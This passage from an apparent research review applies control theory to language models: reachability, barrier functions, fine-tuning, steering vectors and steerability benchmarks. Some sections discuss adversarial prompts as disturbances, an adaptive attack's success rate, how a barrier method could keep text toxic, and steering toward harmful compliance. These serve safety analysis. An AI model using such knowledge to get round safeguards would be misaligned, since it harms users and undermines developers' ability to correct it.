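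Stronger steering helped against the adaptive attack but made Qwen less useful. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. But Qwen then refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%, and its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 56% to 38%.

To cover every hostile user, the disturbance set 𝒲 would have to contain every text that fits in the context. Robust safety would then mean that no prompt can drive the model into the unsafe set, and failing to find such a prompt does not prove that none exists. A smaller 𝒲 makes the problem more tractable, but leaving out the other texts has to be justified. There is no agreed bound on 𝒲, because the right choice depends on who can write to the model and how much harm a failure would do.

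*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment research should nevertheless adopt formal control theory. Its framework has ten layers, from hardware through training and model behaviour to society. A developer would state at which layer each control acts and how it affects the other layers. This would make methods easier to compare. For example, a token filter and an activation barrier act on different states and tolerate different disturbances.

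Perrier discusses the objection that language models are too complex for such methods. He replies that robust and stochastic control exist for uncertain systems, and that bounds that hold with high probability may be more practical than absolute guarantees. His argument for such bounds is reasonable for sampling noise, whose distribution is known, but less convincing for hostile users, because nobody knows the distribution of their messages and that distribution changes when the defence does.

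Another objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier answers that worst-case methods can allow for errors in the objective. They can do so only if someone specifies how large those errors may be, and that bound is missing for learned safety scores. His worked example assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise, so it does not show how to find one.

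### Control for the developer, limits for everyone else

Controllability can be a benefit or a danger, depending on who chooses the input. Soatto and colleagues warn that a skilled adversary could steer a controllable chatbot into any state, while GenCtrl counts wide coverage as a success. A developer wants the reachable set to be large for its own inputs and to contain nothing unsafe for everyone else's, so a single "controllability" score cannot measure both properties.

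Let d be the developer's input, w the user's text and F the set of unsafe outputs. A hidden instruction is a fixed d, and it is safe if it keeps the output outside F for every w. A filter that reads the user's text can choose a different d for each w, so it only needs some safe d to exist for each w, which is easier to satisfy. This advantage of feedback depends on the developer having channels that users lack, such as access to activations or token probabilities.

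*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves, for a continuous-time model of a transformer, that controlling only the first token makes any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a result of this kind for toxicity classifiers that holds for almost every choice of weights. If the assumptions concern only smoothness and the influence of the input, a score that is positive for toxic text can also meet them, and whoever controls the first token could use the same method to keep the text toxic.

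Soatto and colleagues propose two safeguards. The first is to design the sampling process to avoid undesirable states before the text enters them, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles. CBF-LLM comes close to implementing this. The second is to check both the input and the output, because their analysis of meaningful sentences does not bound the effects of arbitrary inputs. In robust control terms, an input check shrinks 𝒲, so the rest of the system has fewer disturbances to withstand. If the check is a learned classifier, however, 𝒲 still includes every harmful text that the classifier wrongly accepts.

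## Fine-tuning as a control input and as a change to the system

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike filters, barriers and steering vectors. Control theory can describe this change in two ways. If the weights are the control input, the question is which behaviours some choice of weights can produce. If the weights are part of the system, fine-tuning replaces that system with another, and prompts and steering vectors may work better or worse on the new one.

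### One set of weights for every text

An operator can choose a new prompt or steering vector for each text, but the same weights process all texts. The weights therefore have to bring many starting states to their respective targets at once. The ability to do this with one shared input is called *ensemble controllability*. Two identical carts lack it because the same pushes change their motion equally, so a cart that starts 5 units ahead at the same speed stays 5 units ahead. Weights can bring different states to different targets because their effect depends on the state. For example, a layer can move only the vectors whose first coordinate exceeds 2.

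In *Measure-to-measure interpolation using Transformers*, Geshkovski, Rigollet and Ruiz-Balet (2024) treat depth as continuous time, so the control input is a schedule of weights θ(t). They represent a text as a cloud of points on a sphere, one for each token. They prove that a single schedule can bring N input clouds arbitrarily close to their N respective target clouds. The result requires vectors with at least three coordinates, a point of the sphere that none of the input clouds covers, and a point that none of the target clouds covers. It also requires a map from each input cloud to its target, which rules out turning two points into three.

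The proof first uses attention to separate overlapping clouds. This is necessary because two texts can share a token, and a network that handled every token separately would have to move "bank" to the same place in a text about rivers and a text about money. Attention makes the movement depend on the rest of the text. Once the clouds are apart, the network can contract them to points, and feed-forward layers, which process each vector separately, move these points to their targets. If every target is a single point, the number of weight changes required grows at most in proportion to N times the number of coordinates d. In the most general case, the construction may need a number of changes exponential in d.

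Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2025), in *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers*, prove that transformers can also hit such targets exactly, and that 2M + 3N blocks are enough for N texts with M target tokens in total (a block is one attention layer and one feed-forward layer). Their example has two sentences with gaps to be filled with "sky" and "ice cream", so M is 3, N is 2 and the formula gives 12 blocks. For a million sentences with one missing token each, the formula gives 5 million blocks, whereas a typical model with 7 billion weights has 32. Fewer may be enough, and Alcalde and colleagues note that real transformers often fit their data well with far fewer blocks than texts.

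The number of parameters also limits how many output vectors fine-tuning can set exactly. A smooth map from P parameters cannot fill a space with more than P dimensions, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. To reach every choice of M target vectors with d coordinates each, a model therefore needs at least d·M parameters. A model with 7 billion weights and d = 4,096 can match at most about 1.7 million arbitrary output vectors. Producing chosen tokens is easier because it does not require exact vectors.

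### Two random blocks are enough

In *Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks*, Marcotte and Bruna (2026) restrict the operator much more. They draw two attention blocks at random and freeze them. The operator chooses only in what order to apply them, for how long, and with which sign. For almost every set of input and target texts, these choices are still enough to map each input exactly to its target.

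The proof uses a non-linear counterpart of Kalman's rank test. Suppose a state has three coordinates and there are two moves. Move g adds 1 to the first coordinate. Move h adds 1 to the second and adds the first coordinate to the third. If we start at (0, 0, 0), apply g and then h, then undo g and then h, the state passes through (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and ends at (0, 0, 1). The third coordinate has changed, although neither move changes it at the starting point. This new direction is the *Lie bracket* of the two moves. If the moves and their repeated brackets span all directions everywhere in a connected region, and every move can run backwards, the operator can get from any state in the region to any other.

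As with soft prompts for a random transformer, success here is not evidence of learning, because the operator's schedule contains all the information about the task. Marcotte and Bruna also give no limit on the depth required.

The paper's main theorem lets every token attend to all others, but in most language models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself, so in a network made only of such attention layers, its update is linear. If the first-token vectors of three texts initially satisfy x³ = x¹ + x², where the superscripts label the texts, they still do at every later layer, so the network can't reach targets that break this relation. When there are more texts than coordinates, the vectors always satisfy some linear relation of this kind. Feed-forward layers are non-linear, so a complete transformer need not have this restriction.

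A similar restriction appears in *Exact ensemble controllability for neural differential equations via neural interpolation* (2026). If a function with one hidden layer, tanh units and an invertible output matrix sends 0 to 0, it must send z and −z to opposite points. With a second hidden layer, hitting N targets reduces to solving N linear equations.

### From existence to training

In fine-tuning, a developer controls the weights only indirectly, by choosing examples and training settings. Gradient descent then computes new weights from the old ones. The practical reachable set is the set of weights that some such training run can produce. The interpolation theorems do not describe this set, because they construct suitable weights without showing that training would find them.

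Alcalde and colleagues derive a partial check on whether training has found the best weights. Suppose the training loss is the error plus ε‖θ‖², a penalty on large weights, and that some weights θ* fit the data exactly. The minimum loss is then at most ε‖θ*‖², the loss at θ*. If the loss stays above this bound, training has not found the best weights. They tried this with a one-block network and ten sequences, whose targets came from a network of the same design with ‖θ*‖² = 62.53. For ε = 0.0001 the bound is about 0.006, and training took roughly 10,000 passes through the data to get below it. A loss below the bound doesn't prove that the weights are the best ones, and in real fine-tuning nobody knows θ*.

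The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting weights. According to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, models adapt best to supervised fine-tuning well before the point in pretraining when they perform best on factual questions.

The theorems also fix the model's outputs only for N texts, so two sets of weights can give the same outputs for those texts and different outputs for every other text. A developer can add texts to which the replies should stay the same, but can never list everything a user might write. This is a problem in practice because fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated requests.

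### Control energy across post-training

In the second reading, fine-tuning changes the matrices A(l) that carry a push from layer to layer. Developers often post-train a model in stages. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. *A Control-Theoretic Account of Cognitive Effort in Language Models* (Garg, NeurIPS 2025 workshop poster) compares a baseline with the result of each stage. It fits linear maps between successive layers and uses them to compute controllability Gramians, the matrices that determine the minimum input energy needed to reach each target.

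The minimum control energy rose at every stage, and the Gramians had fewer large eigenvalues, which correspond to directions that need little energy. If an eigenvalue falls from 4 to 2, for example, the energy needed to move one unit in its direction rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Garg concludes that steering remains possible but low-energy directions become scarce.

Fine-tuning also rotated the directions that require the least and the most input energy. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and a target lies along the direction that requires the least energy, so reaching it takes 0.25. If the directions turn by 30 degrees, reaching the same target takes 0.44, although the eigenvalues have not changed. An operator can avoid this increase by recomputing the target direction after fine-tuning instead of reusing the old one.

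Garg's conversational prompts needed more energy than the mathematical ones, contrary to the intuition that mathematics is harder. The energy therefore depends on the prompt, so the target appears to be the state that the model itself reaches on that prompt. That would fit *Application of Linear Control Theory to a Simple Cognitive Model*, which treats effort as the energy needed to support states that deviate from a system's own dynamics. The energy needed to produce a behaviour that a user or developer wants is a different quantity and could change differently.

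The abstract gives the direction of these changes, but not their size or the names of the models. Because each stage builds on the previous one, the later increases may come from the total amount of training. Longer activation vectors could also produce increases. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every activation vector and changed nothing else, the same relative change would take four times the energy.

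Fine-tuning can also make a model easier to steer if that is its purpose. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) worked with Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. They trained 16 of the 3,072 residual-stream coordinates in each of its 32 layers to indicate which concepts the coming text requires. They intended these coordinates only as indicators, but the model reorganized around them, which made them usable as controls.

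### When steering vectors begin to work

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, studied an earlier stage of training, using checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model with 7 billion weights, taken every 15,000 steps. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue, with a tenth of the data used for the finished chat model, CrystalChat. At each checkpoint, they computed a steering vector for each of six emotions from pairs of short scenarios and added it in the top ten layers. ChatGPT rated how strongly the replies expressed the emotion.

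The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end of training. Angry text was reachable through one input channel, the prompt, well before it was reachable through the other, the steering vector.

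They also steered towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. This lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. On two of the sets, accuracy improved only at the final checkpoint.

She and colleagues attribute the change to concepts becoming linearly separable. Before 48% of training, the anger direction looked like noise in every layer, while after 68% it aligned well with the activations in the higher layers. A similar analysis of Amber, another model of the same size, supports the pattern. Separability alone cannot be enough for steering, though, since Xun's early probes on Pythia detected their targets well but rarely worked for steering.

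The change may look sharp partly because of how it was measured. The main experiments used one steering strength for all checkpoints, so a vector whose effect grew gradually could seem to switch on when it became strong enough to change the words of the reply. The ratings also used CrystalChat's steered reply as the example of a perfect 10, which may favour checkpoints that resemble the finished model.

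CrystalChat, the most heavily fine-tuned model in the series, gave the best steering results. This is compatible with Garg's finding, because She and colleagues measured behaviour at a fixed steering strength, while Garg measured control energy in a linear model. But it is a reason not to treat higher control energy after fine-tuning as proof that steering works less well.

### Less steerable or more stable

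A rise in control energy could mean that a model resists its operator or that it resists disturbances, and the energy alone doesn't show which. In a system with a single coordinate, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), we can compare the energy needed to get from 0 to 1 in two steps with what remains of a disturbance of size 1 after two steps.

| System | Energy | Disturbance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| original: a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
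| more stable: a = 0.5, b = 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| weaker input: a = 1, b = 0.79 | 0.8 | 1 |

Both changes raise the energy by 60%. The first makes the system damp out three quarters of a disturbance, while the second only makes the operator's input less effective.

An experiment on a language model would therefore have to measure both quantities at every post-training stage. At each stage, the operator would compute a new steering vector for a wanted behaviour, such as formality, and find the smallest dose that produces it. Random pushes at an early layer would serve as the disturbances. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) scales pushes to the length of the residual-stream vector, which suggests a suitable unit for the dose. It also distinguishes the dose that triggers a behaviour from the dose at which the output collapses, and steering is useful only between the two. The possible explanations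 predict different results for this experiment.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Relative dose with a new vector | Relative trace of a random push in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| more stable | larger | smaller |
| less steerable | larger | unchanged |
| directions rotated | unchanged, but larger with the old vector | unchanged |
| activations longer | unchanged | unchanged |

To separate each method's effect from that of additional training, every method should start from the same baseline, and one copy of that baseline should receive the same amount of training on neutral text.

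The experiment also needs a vector for an unwanted behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests. If the dose for compliance rises while the dose for formality stays the same, the model has become harder to misuse through its activations without becoming harder for the developer to correct. If both rise, it has become harder to misuse and harder to correct.

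## How well the formal measures match steering in practice

Reachable sets and control energy describe what an operator could achieve with the right input. Most studies of steerability don't use control theory and instead measure how often people or programs get the output they want. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses "controllability" differently, to mean a model's ability to regulate its own activations when prompted to.

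### Outputs that people cannot obtain

A user may fail to get an output because the model cannot produce it, or because the user cannot find the input that leads to it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two causes. Let S be the *producible set*, which contains everything the model can generate, and let r(x) be the value of an output x to the user. If h is the output that the user ends up with, then

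r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)],

where r*(X) is the highest value of any output at all and r*(S) is the highest value in the producible set. The first bracket is the *producibility gap* and the second is the *steerability gap*. If the ideal picture is worth 10, the best picture the model can draw is worth 9, and the user's picture is worth 4, the gaps are 1 and 5. The producible set corresponds to the reachable set in control theory, whereas "reachable" in the paper's title means obtainable by an actual person.

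To measure the second gap alone, Vafa and colleagues sampled an output from a model and asked people to reproduce it with the same model. In the main study, 277 people tried to recreate 554 images with ten image generators and had five attempts per image. Other people rated 60% of the results as unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

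Although the users had feedback after every attempt, much of their improvement came simply from trying several prompts. A language model that rewrote the user's first prompt without seeing either image achieved 52% of the users' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% of it with 20 attempts.

A smaller study asked people to make language models reproduce 118 rewritten headlines. Their prompts could not include words that appeared only in the target headline, so they could not just type the answer. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results. However, the ban shrinks the set of allowed inputs, so some headlines may be impossible to produce. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

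Stable Diffusion 1.4 was easier to steer through a different input channel. In a test, 500 people either rewrote their prompts or chose between variations of the current image, with the amount of variation tuned by reinforcement learning. Choosing images roughly doubled the average gain in similarity, from 0.025 to 0.053, and raised the share of users whose last image was better than their first from 55% to 74%.

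The steerability gap is not useful on its own, because a model that always produces the same image has a gap of zero. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image generator to fewer random seeds, users came closer to their targets, but the generator could produce fewer different images.

### Accuracy and side effects

Chang and colleagues measure how a result misses the request. They score texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text is a point in four dimensions. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the requested point and z the result. The *steering error* is the distance ‖z − z*‖. *Miscalibration* is the part of the error along the requested change, z* − z₀, divided by the size of that change. *Orthogonality* measures side effects. It is the part of the error at right angles to the requested change, divided by the size of the change the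 model made, ‖z − z₀‖.

Suppose a user wants to raise a text's difficulty from 0.2 to 0.6 and keep its formality at 0.5, and the model returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.9. The requested change is (0.4, 0) and the actual change is (0.3, 0.4), so the steering error, which is the distance between them, is about 0.41. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested 0.4, or 0.25. Orthogonality is the unrequested 0.4 change in formality divided by the length of the actual change, 0.5, which gives 0.8.

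Chang and colleagues tested 2,048 requests, each of which changed three of the four attributes. Llama3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Increasing Llama3.1 from 8 to 70 billion weights reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly fell with size, and the lowest median for any model on a single attempt was 0.718. More detailed prompts also reduced miscalibration much more than side effects.

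Reinforcement learning on the steering error worked better. In a simpler test with two attributes, it lowered the average error of Llama3.1-8B from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts without this training. Average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the starting figure is misleadingly low because the untrained model returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

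Chang and colleagues also report that training made the attributes more independent, because side effects became about equally large for requests that follow the usual link between difficulty and formality and for requests that go against it. But this happened mostly because side effects grew for requests that follow the link, whose orthogonality score (higher is worse) rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for requests that go against it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

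### Targets of increasing precision

The specificity of the target also matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark of 72 concepts about language features, sentiment and personality. Its targets have three levels of specificity: what to express, such as enthusiasm (Level 1); how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis (Level 2); and particular wording, such as the word "hooray" (Level 3).

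A language model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 give 2, although their ordinary average is 3. The table shows the published results averaged over the three domains and three models of 7 to 9 billion weights.

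| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| difference of averages | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| trained steering vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

At level 1, steering vectors did about as well as a plain prompt. At level 3, steering with the difference of averages was barely better than no steering, and stronger steering often damaged the reply without producing the required wording. This may be because a required word such as "hooray" belongs in only one place, whereas steering adds the same vector at every token.

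Fixed vectors do worst at controlling wording, and reachability does not predict this failure. The formal result is most favourable for wording because it assumes the operator can choose any new vector for each token, and such an operator can obtain almost any wording.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness using a much larger dataset. The dataset, ASTEER, contains 1.4 million steered replies from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion weights, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and up to 45 steering strengths. A language model labelled each reply as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently).

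Steering succeeded in 7% to 15% of cases for surface features such as emojis, and in 13% to 30% for mid-level behaviours such as asking a clarifying question, depending on the model and method. These averages include steering strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better.

As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and was very narrow for some. Linear models fail for large steering inputs, so the layer gains that Nettasinghe and Joseph predicted help estimate when a concept will appear, but not when the text will become incoherent.

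Fan and colleagues also built a predictor, SteerBoost. The model first writes six tokens with steering and then processes the same tokens without it, so any difference in activations comes from the steering vector. A set of decision trees uses these differences to predict the outcome of the whole reply.

The reported metric for the SteerBoost predictor is macro-F1, which averages a score over the three outcomes. For each outcome, the score combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases the predictor found. Random guessing gives at most 0.33. For difference-of-averages vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 new ones. For vectors from probes, it scored 0.65 to 0.69 on new concepts. It identified 87% to 93% of the oversteered replies but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as understeered.

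The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the information the trees used, and the direction of the change in activations mattered more than its size. Trying up to 20 of SteerBoost's top-ranked steering strengths gave about 98% of the successes of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens.

SteerBoost has to apply the steering before it can predict the result, whereas Kalman's controllability test needs only the system's equations. SteerBoost is therefore more like a sensor than a test of that kind. An operator could use it for feedback by restarting with a different steering strength when it predicts failure from the first tokens.

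### Separation is an unreliable guide

A predictor that used only the examples from which the operator computes the steering vector would need less computation. If the activations for formal and casual texts form two well-separated groups, one might expect the difference between their averages to steer well.

On multiple-choice questions, the formal measures often match how well steering works. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours on Llama2-7B-chat and found larger effects where the activations for examples with and without the behaviour were better separated. But steering moved about a third of individual answers in the wrong direction overall, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

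*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) computes a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the total variance within the groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, defined as the change in the model's preference per unit of steering strength. Some of this correlation may follow from the definitions, because a longer difference vector raises the ratio and, unless the operator rescales it, also makes each unit of strength change the activations more.

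Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between separation and the trait's strength in open-ended replies, with a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They did not divide the separation by the spread within the groups, which may explain part of the disagreement. It may also be that steering which changes the model's preference between two answers can ruin a longer text. Their steered replies averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompting.

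The fit between a concept and the model's output layer may be a better predictor of steering success. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applied the output layer directly to intermediate activations and measured how often it gave the right token. Across 24 concept families, this accuracy correlated with the steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. But steering can work without such a fit. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), vectors made a Llama model name the first letter of a word with 96% accuracy, although applying the output layer to the activations gave the right answer only 5% of the time.

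A layer's general sensitivity to perturbations does not measure its gain in the wanted direction. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a correlation of −0.706 between sensitivity to perturbations and steering effectiveness, so more sensitive layers tended to be less effective for steering.

### Why similar texts respond differently

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, trace the unpredictability of individual cases to the geometry of the activations. If independent concepts have perpendicular directions, as is commonly assumed, an operator can change one without affecting the others. But a space with d coordinates has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap.

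In their account, each text has its own *axis*, an arrow from its current representation to that of a fluent text expressing the target concept. A steering vector computed from other texts rarely points exactly along this axis. The deviation lies mainly in a plane perpendicular to the axis, which gives the structure its cylindrical shape. The deviation helps the concept appear in some directions within this plane, called *sensitive sectors*, and delays or suppresses it in others.

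Gao and colleagues argue that the axis does not determine the sectors, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. Suppose three concepts change the representation by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A total change of (1, 1) may then come from the first two together or from the third alone.

They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B. As they had predicted, shrinking the part of the vector that deviated from the axis delayed the concept's appearance but kept the replies coherent at higher strengths. Texts with similar axes did not respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). This fits the hypothesis, but a noisy measurement would also give a correlation near zero. Individual texts gave more direct evidence, because their helpful and harmful directions stayed largely the same as the push along the axis grew.

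The mathematical definition of the sectors does not work as written, because the same deviation can count as both sensitive and insensitive. Under the definition, a deviation is a weighted sum of the concepts' components in the plane, and it is sensitive if the target's weight exceeds the sum of the other weights. But the components add up to zero, so adding the same number to every weight leaves the deviation unchanged. For example, if the target's component is (1, 0) and the other two concepts have components (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the deviation (1, 0) can have weights 1, 0 and 0, which make it sensitive. It can also have weights 2, 1 and 1, which make it insensitive because 2 does not exceed 1 + 1. The support for the sectors therefore comes from the experiments.

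The claim about unpredictability also covers only predictions made from the axis and the steering vector. SteerBoost uses the model's actual response to the vector, so the two results are compatible. Both suggest that one has to test a steering vector on each text.

### What each measure captures

Like the cart at (3, 1), a model can reach a target without staying there. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept over 20-turn conversations. The share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, from 93% to 80% with the paper's proposed steering method, and from 36% to 10% with a difference of averages. Feedback can correct such drift. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a Llama model exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns but kept to it again after a reminder.

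Robustness to changed conditions also needs its own test. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), for example, is a stress test that scores success at the target separately from accuracy on ordinary tasks. The table compares what the measures capture.

| Measure | An input exists | Ease of finding it | Accuracy | Side effects | Persistence over turns | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| classical controllability | yes | no | no | only if the target fixes the whole state | no | no |
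| k-ε controllability | yes, as a lower limit | no | no | no | no | no |
| GenCtrl's coverage and calibration | for sampled inputs | for one scripted user | yes | no | no | across starting prompts |
| Vafa and colleagues | assumed | yes | yes | as part of overall similarity | no | no |
| Chang and colleagues | with repeated attempts | by number of attempts | yes | yes | no | no |
| Xu and colleagues | no | no | yes | on fluency and instructions | no | no |
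| Fan and colleagues | among tested strengths | by cost of the search | success or type of failure | on coherence | no | no |
| *FaithSteer-BENCH* | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Control theory has tools for most of what classical controllability omits. A tolerance around the target, as in GenCtrl, accounts for accuracy, and a stated set of disturbances accounts for robustness. To account for persistence, the definition can require that some input keeps the output in the target set at every later turn.

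An operator can limit side effects with a constraint or a penalty. Suppose each unit of one edit raises difficulty and formality by 1, and each unit of another raises only formality by 1. The lowest-energy way to raise difficulty by 1 is one unit of the first edit, which has an energy of 1 but also raises formality by 1. Keeping formality unchanged requires adding −1 unit of the second edit, which doubles the energy to 2. If the operator instead raises difficulty by 1 while minimizing the energy plus the squared change in formality, the amount of the second edit is −0.5, formality rises by 0.5 and the energy is 1.25.

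Without the second edit, no input could change difficulty alone, and the rank test for the two outputs would fail. In language models, too, it matters whether a side effect is impossible to avoid or only hard to avoid. Chang and colleagues found rewrites with smaller side effects by sampling repeatedly, which suggests that at least some side effects are only hard to avoid.

Ease of finding an input is harder to add to the formal measures. The size of the input does not measure it, since a four-token string of gibberish is short but almost impossible for a person to discover. Counting attempts could work instead, but the count depends on who is searching.
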